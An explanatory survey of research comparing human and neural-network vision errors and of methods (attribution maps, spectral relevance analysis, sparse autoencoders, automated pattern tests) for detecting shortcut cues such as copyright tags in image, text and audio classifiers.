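*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to 52 networks and 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and rotated, noisy or low-contrast photographs. Ninety people completed 85,120 trials in a laboratory, seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the 17 sets. BiT-M, SWSL and Noisy Student are convolutional networks trained on larger image collections than ImageNet.

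| Network | Training images | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 1 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-101) | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| SWSL (ResNeXt-101) | 940 million | 69.8% | 0.237 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |

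The best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but κ between people and networks remained well below κ between people. Networks trained on more images generally had a higher κ with people, though Noisy Student was a clear exception. Noisy Student and people were both right or both wrong on 76.4% of images, slightly more than for CLIP (75.8%), but more of that agreement was expected by chance because Noisy Student was more accurate.

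The effect of larger training sets varied by image type. On five image sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture), people were more accurate than the networks, and a network's accuracy almost perfectly predicted its κ with people. On the other twelve, where networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks did not have a higher κ. Part of this pattern may be arithmetic, because the maximum possible κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches people's and falls again once the network passes them.

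Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same photographs, and with another ResNet-50 trained on repainted ones. On line drawings, κ was 0.68 with VGG-16 and 0.10 with the other ResNet-50. Sharing training data also mattered more than sharing an architecture on the other four sets in this comparison, though only slightly for silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). The two ResNet-50s may also have differed more in accuracy than ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did, which would also lower κ.

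CLIP's higher κ has no single known cause. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs relabelled by CLIP didn't reproduce it, so better labels probably aren't the cause. A version of CLIP built on ResNet-50 instead of a transformer did poorly on altered images, so the training method alone isn't enough to explain it.

### Newer models

Imagen, a model that makes pictures from text, set a new record for human-like errors on these 17 sets. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) used it as a classifier and found that its κ with people was higher than that of the previous record holder, a very large vision transformer called ViT-22B, but still substantially lower than κ between people. Imagen was never trained to classify images, so its result is evidence that the training task matters as well as the number of images.

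Models trained on billions of web images have probably seen blur and noise before, so *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) uses six distortions they are less likely to have seen. One rebuilds each photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small patches from unrelated photographs. The best models matched the best of 19 people on three distortions and did far better on the other three. Error consistency (κ) between people and models varied widely but stayed below about 0.45. Some models still classified objects correctly when patches covered about nine tenths of them, probably by using the visible background.

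Li and colleagues conclude that the newer models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. But only one person viewed each image in their experiment, so they couldn't calculate κ between people. Without that reference, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between people and models comes from people's own random errors. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) made this comparison on distorted images and found that, for almost every model, κ was higher between people than between people and the model.

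Vision-language models that answer in words also do poorly on different types of items than people do. *GestaltBench* (2026) tests whether they can combine local details into a larger picture. On one type of item, the best model scored 88% and people averaged 71%, but on another the best model scored 18% and people 89%. When three models and two people answered the same 60 questions, GPT-5.5 scored 18%, GLM-5V-Turbo 28%, Qwen3.7-Plus 30% and the people 67%. With accuracies this far apart, even the best of the three models could not have a κ with people above about 0.35.

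κ also becomes less useful as models approach perfect accuracy. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out that a model's κ with people must then approach zero, because it has almost no errors left to share. A fall in κ among the most accurate models therefore isn't enough to show that their rules have moved away from people's.

A model's average κ with people can exceed the average κ between people. Suppose three people with 80% accuracy make independent errors, so that κ between any two of them is zero. A model that was correct on exactly the items that at least two of them got right would have a κ of 0.39 with each person.

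### How many trials a ranking needs

Most early studies reported κ for individual models without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing trials at random from the original data, with repeats allowed, and recalculating κ each time. If two observers have a true κ of 0.5 and each classify 400 images, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly as large as the difference between people and machines in the 2021 study.

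They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. The width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so 1,000 trials would reduce it to about 0.13. Reducing it to 0.03, about the difference between CLIP and BiT-M in the table, would take about 18,000 trials. Averaging over several people and many types of image, as the 2021 benchmark does, also makes the result more precise. Still, 1,000 trials is a practical minimum and doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking of similar models.

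When Klein and colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data, people still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. Rankings from repeated samples had an average correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.88 with the original ranking. Since τ is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, about 94% of pairs of models kept their order, not 88% as the paper states.

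Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, uses the same human data. CLIP had the highest κ there too, but any of the top ten models could have been second. Differences in training can also change κ by as much as the gaps between models. The 2021 results include two ResNet-50s trained without adversarial changes, whose κ with people was 0.208 and 0.178.

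### Which parts of an image people and networks use

Two observers can give the same answer after looking at different parts of an image. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared these parts for people and networks, using data from the online game ClickMe. A player marks the regions of a photograph that seem most useful for recognising the object, and a partner tries to name the object from those regions alone. Combining many players' choices produced human importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs.

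For each of 84 networks, the researchers made a comparable map from the gradient of the network's score. They calculated the rank correlation between the network's map and the human map, and divided it by the correlation between maps from different groups of people. A score of 100% therefore means a network agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

DenseNet-121 agreed most with people, at 38%. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, agreement tended to fall as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, reached 22% agreement, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks made more use of the surroundings. About half of the networks matched people's maps no better than did a single average map that favoured the centre of every image.

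In ClickMe, the partner was a neural network, so players may have learned to mark what helped that network. This is unlikely to explain the decline, which also appeared in a smaller collection of 200 images from a game with human partners. A more serious limitation is that people marked regions they thought would help someone else, while a gradient measures the effect of tiny changes to pixels, which may not match the effect of removing a region.

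For this reason, Fel and colleagues also tested how people and networks used the marked regions. They revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels against a noisy background, and 199 people had about half a second to decide whether each image showed an animal. They then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more pixels appeared. Again, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to behave less like people.

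This decline can be avoided. The researchers added a term to the training loss that penalises differences between a network's importance maps and people's. Training a vision transformer this way raised its agreement with the human maps from 28.7% to 72.6% and also improved its ImageNet accuracy. The higher agreement is expected because the training rewarded it, but the network also became more human-like in the test with partly hidden images, which was not part of its training.

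*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that the trend continued. On three benchmarks, networks' resemblance to the perception and brain activity of people and other primates had levelled off, and in some cases declined, as the networks reached or exceeded human accuracy. The 2021 finding that larger training sets often raised κ is compatible with this, because a network can share more errors with people while using different parts of the image. Importance maps are useful here because their agreement with people, unlike κ, doesn't have to fall as accuracy approaches 100%.

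Fel and colleagues offer two explanations for the decline. Newer networks may exploit more of ImageNet's shortcuts, or they may use valid evidence that people don't. Importance maps can't distinguish between these explanations, because networks would use regions people ignore in either case.

When people and models are compared on the smallest recognisable piece of an image, the drop in accuracy also depends partly on whose recognition determined where the cropping stopped. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. The last step lowered people's accuracy by 71 percentage points on average, but computer vision models' accuracy by only 14. The researchers took this as evidence that people use features the models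 lack. But when a machine chose the pieces, the drop was moderately large for a neural network and small for people.

### Choosing the odd one out

Similarity judgements can reveal differences even when people and a network name every object correctly. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses an odd-one-out task, in which people see three images and pick the one least like the other two. The network represents each image internally as a list of numbers, and its odd one out is the image left after the two with the most similar lists are paired. Odd-one-out accuracy is how often the network's choice matches the human choice, and guessing gives 33%.

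For example, suppose the images show a cat on a sofa, a dog on grass and an empty sofa. People might group the two animals and pick the empty sofa as the odd one out. If the network's similarity scores are 0.5 for the cat and the dog, 0.7 for the cat and the empty sofa, and 0.2 for the dog and the empty sofa, it pairs the cat with the empty sofa and picks the dog. The network may still label all three images correctly, so an accuracy test wouldn't expose the difference. The choice alone doesn't show whether the network paired the two images because of the sofa, the indoor lighting or a similar colour.

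The researchers then trained a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the numbers in the representation, to match people's choices. The transformation substantially increased agreement on images it hadn't been trained on and on two other collections of human similarity judgements. Since a linear transformation can't add information about an image, the original representation must already have contained much of the necessary information, but weighted differently. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025) extends this work to several levels of abstraction and adds a new collection of human judgements called Levels.

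*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) makes both kinds of comparison. It measures how often a model's odd-one-out choice matches the most common human choice, and for tasks with a correct answer, it calculates κ from the share of ten people who got each item right. The two measures can disagree because a network can group images as people do and still classify them by other cues. Similarly, better agreement after the linear transformation shows what information the representation contains, but not which parts of it the network uses to decide, because the network's own classifications don't pass through the transformation.

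## Searching for unknown cues with explanations and internal features

Most tests of a decision rule work only if someone already suspects the cue, and a language model's stated reasons may leave it out. To find unsuspected cues, researchers score the parts of an input by their influence on the output or examine the network's internal features.

### Clever Hans and the horse photographs

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Machine-learning researchers use the term "Clever Hans predictor" for a model that succeeds by using an incidental cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes one that recognised horses in PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs.

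Researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older model that works from statistics of small image patches. The two ranked horse pictures above other pictures almost equally well, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. They then calculated attribution maps, which score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. On one horse picture, the network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's map highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, and nobody had noticed them for almost a decade.

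To follow up on the map, the researchers erased the tag, and the older model no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model labelled the picture "horse". Erasing the tag hardly affected the neural network.

Most horse pictures have no tag, so the older model must also have used other cues. To find them without reading thousands of maps, Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis:

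1. Calculate a map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering, a method that works from the similarities between them.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to see whether the groups are well separated, then inspect the distinct ones.

The horse maps formed four groups. One centred on horses and riders, and another on hurdles and other parts of the riding setting. The remaining two centred on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

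The method's result for the neural network is better evidence that it can find an unsuspected cue, because the researchers already knew about the tag. They had padded photographs to a square by repeating the border pixels, which for aeroplanes usually produced plain blue strips. Clustering revealed a group of aeroplane maps that highlighted these strips, which people had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

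*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested the method on a known shortcut, with half of the handwritten zeros coloured red. The maps separated into two groups, one based on colour and the other on the digit's shape.

### How attribution maps are calculated

The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how much a class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. A large gradient doesn't mean that the pixel contributed much. Suppose a score is 3x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is 0.1 and x₂ is 2. The gradients are 3 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first, but it adds only 0.3 to the score, while x₂ adds 1. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

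Gradients can also vanish when there is plenty of evidence. If a score is x₁ + x₂ but can't exceed 1, and both inputs are 1, then a small change to either input has no effect. Both gradients are zero, although either input alone would produce the full score. Integrated gradients avoids this by following a path from a blank baseline to the real input:

attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient along the path

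In this example, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5. The two attributions add up to the score.

Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

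Here R is a unit's share of the output, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer. If a unit has a share of 6 and receives contributions of 2 and 1, the units that supplied them get shares of 4 and 2.

Any of these methods can highlight a cow's flank, but the highlighted area doesn't show whether the network used the flank's colour, texture or outline.

### Maps that barely change when the weights do

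A map that outlines the object may not reflect what a network has learned, because an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no trained network, also outlines the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. A map that describes the learned rule should change when the trained weights are replaced, so they replaced the weights with random values, one layer after another from the output down, and recalculated the maps at each step.

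Randomizing the network's weights changed plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU unit, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

With integrated gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, but the signed scores lost their correlation with the original ones almost immediately. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. A black background pixel has a value of zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are, and a map of a white digit on black shows the digit even for an untrained network.

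The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they predicted those labels for more than 95% of the training images. These networks had only memorised the labels and did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

In a follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the maps from every tested method that left the gradients unmodified changed when the network's weights were randomized. This suggests that guided backpropagation is insensitive to the weights because it discards part of the gradient. Sensitivity to the weights is only a minimum requirement, since a map can have it and still highlight the wrong cue.

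One version of relevance propagation gives the same scores as gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms, so its maps can mislead viewers in the same way. The researchers confirmed the conclusion about the copyright tag by editing the pictures, so it doesn't depend on the map being accurate.

### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Lapuschkin and colleagues' examples show that maps can lead people to an unknown cue, but not how often they do. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

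They then tested which networks had learned the shortcut by adding it to images that each network had put in other classes. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of these images moved to the shortcut's class. Networks for which every planted shortcut moved less than 10% of the images served as normal controls.

The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Identical maps would score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

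| Method | Bone age, relies on tag | Bone age, normal | Dog breeds, relies on tag | Dog breeds, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often did so almost as strongly when it didn't. For dog breeds, the normal network's gradient maps were even closer to the ideal than those of the network that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag could therefore lead someone to reject a sound network. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

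Someone who doesn't know about the tag may have only untagged images, and then no map can highlight it. On untagged images of hands, the maps of the two kinds of network had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. The maps did differ, but two normal networks might differ as much, and a user with a single network has nothing to compare it with.

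The most direct evidence comes from a study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts.

People who weren't warned gave the classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4 if they saw only its predictions, and 3 if they also saw any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations reduced their confidence but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected it, giving it a median rating of 2, compared with 3 for the normal classifier. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines, so it can detect reliance on a tag only if the user thinks to test for tags.

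*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also evaluates whether explanations can reveal shortcuts that users don't know about, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be effective.

### Removing features from a classifier

An attribution map shows where a cue is, and a person still has to work out what it is. Internal features might be easier to name, but they rarely correspond to single units, because networks can store many overlapping features in the same units. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that learns to describe this activity as a sum of a few features from a long list:

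x = f₁(x)v₁ + f₂(x)v₂ + … + b + error

Here x is the model's activity at one stage, b is a constant, each v is a fixed pattern of activity, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training penalises both the error and the total of the f values, so most features are inactive for any one input.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to repair a classifier whose training data contained a perfect shortcut. It had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse a woman. As with the COVID-19 detectors trained on separate collections, there were no mismatched examples from which to calculate worst-group accuracy. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

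1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance would change if each feature were set to zero, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these features most, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased data without those features.

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model. The first step found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender. A value of 50% means the output carried no information about gender.

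| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the features almost eliminated the dependence on gender, and retraining brought accuracy close to that of a classifier trained on balanced data. The same procedure didn't work with individual units, because people could interpret almost none of them.

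*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the test on three language models with another way of selecting features, and matched or slightly exceeded SHIFT's accuracy on professions.

These results show that people can remove a shortcut without examples that break the correlation, but they are weaker evidence that people can discover a shortcut they don't suspect. Marks and colleagues had chosen gender as the shortcut and judged the features themselves, so they knew what they might find. The dog-breed study tested whether such knowledge matters by comparing warned and unwarned groups, and a similar comparison would be useful here.

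### Features that fail on shifted data

The procedure also assumes that a feature means what its label suggests. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms". When used alone to detect the phrase "living room", it had an AUC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French translations. It didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Someone judging features for relevance would reasonably keep this one, but the classifier would still fail on French.

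Classifiers built on autoencoder features often did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations when the researchers tested both on eight shifted datasets. Reliance on irrelevant features explained little of this, because the relevant features themselves failed to generalize to the shifted data. When a language model ranked the features by relevance and the researchers kept only the top one, AUC rose by just 0.024 on the "living room" task and 0.052 on another.

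Features can also fail on new data in the same language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the given text. The best feature was about 80% accurate on the data used to find it, but the top features did poorly on a set of yes/no questions. Other features did well there, so the model contained useful features that the search had missed. The accuracy of simple linear classifiers also varied on new data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) suggests that one reason is that a model can store more features than it has units. A label that depends simply on the features may then depend on the units in a more complicated way, so a linear classifier trained on the units can fail on new combinations of features.

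Confounded data also make it hard to tell what a unit represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that is active for each of them could represent either profession or gender, and it is impossible to tell which from that dataset alone. Marks and colleagues partly avoided this problem by interpreting their features on a large general collection of text instead of the biographies.

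Features have nevertheless led researchers to a shortcut that nobody planted. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a punctuation feature distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They could have found this without an autoencoder, since a logistic regression classifier trained on the same data also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on other text.

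### From a candidate cue to a test

In each successful case, researchers use a map or feature to identify a possible cue, change that cue, and measure how the output changes. Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's workings should be falsifiable in this way. The claim about the copyright tag was falsifiable because it predicted that the model would label a car "horse" if the tag were added to the image.

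Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the whole sequence for text classifiers. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system keeps the patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and a different model checks the edits. The effect is

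Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where the label is the one associated with the pattern. The classifier counts as using the pattern if this probability falls by more than a set threshold on average and the drop is statistically significant.

The search found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including the shared words and negations that earlier researchers had identified by hand. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by about ten, but the test did not show that either model used it.

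On film reviews, none of the 13 patterns the system could test had a significant effect. These patterns were sentiment words, which the model is supposed to use. The edits had to preserve the review's opinion, so other words probably supplied the same evidence.

Retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns also raised its worst-group accuracy at detecting toxic comments, from 59.0% to 71.8% on a dataset of online comments. An earlier method that used groups labelled by people had reached 70.1%.

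In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the right answer. But removing a pattern can change other things about a text, and the system removes patterns together when they occur together, so the measured effect may overstate the influence of any one of them. The system also can't find cues, such as topic or style, that are hard to write as a true-or-false rule.

SpurLens, which Hosseini and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for misleading cues in models that take both images and text. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that it compares accuracy on inputs that happen to contain a cue with accuracy on inputs that don't, without changing the cue itself. A difference in accuracy could therefore have another cause. For example, fire hydrants photographed away from a street might also be smaller or partly hidden.

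### Scoring a detector with planted shortcuts

When a search finds a shortcut in an ordinary network, nobody knows how many others it missed, because no complete list exists. Researchers can identify false alarms by testing whether a suspected cue affects the network's output, but they can't test cues they don't suspect. Planting a shortcut gives them a known cue that the search should find. They must also confirm that the network learned it, since a search that doesn't report an unused cue hasn't missed anything.

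Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) tested a search for shortcuts in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*. They trained two classifiers to recognise each of five kinds of sound. One trained on clips that also contained a companion sound, such as laughter with applause, and the other trained on clips without it.

The method divides a clip into 0.1-second segments and masks some of them to see how the classifier's output changes. The search for sufficient input subsets does much the same with pixels. The method then keeps the most important 10% of the clip and silences the rest. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and a language model summarises the descriptions of 30 clips into recurring concepts. The method accepts a concept if at least three of the six models support it.

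The table gives the average of two accuracies, one for the target sound and one for all the other sounds together. The number before each arrow is for test clips with the companion sound, and the number after is for clips without it.

| Target and companion | Trained with companion | Trained without companion | Companion-related concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94.3% → 86.8% | 80.1% → 89.9% | Laughter |
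| Dog, clock | 79.1% → 79.7% | 82.1% → 85.6% | None |
| Bird, wind | 88.9% → 71.3% | 84.5% → 76.2% | Continuous sound |
| Car, male speech | 89.7% → 76.7% | 81.3% → 80.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 84.7% → 57.9% | 82.9% → 82.9% | Speaking |

Four classifiers became significantly less accurate without the companion sound, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that these had learned the shortcut. The search clearly identified three of the four sounds but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. It did not falsely flag the clock, which the dog classifier had not learned to use, or the companion sounds in the classifiers trained without them.

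The evidence that the classifier learned a shortcut is strongest for liquids. The classifier trained without speech did equally well on both sets of test clips, so the large drop in the other classifier was probably due to the missing speech. For birds, about half of the drop also appeared in the classifier trained without wind, which suggests that the windy clips were simply easier. The bird classifier may therefore have depended less on wind than the drop implies. The search's description of this shortcut was also the least clear.

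The count of false alarms covers only the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the search also reported "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion". The researchers attribute "explosion" to a misheard burst of applause and "beep" to music cut off abruptly. Of the 30 applause clips, 21 had labels for crowd sounds and 15 for music. These labels show that the sounds were present, but not that the classifier relied on them. Removing the music from the clips and measuring the accuracy again would test whether the classifier relied on music.
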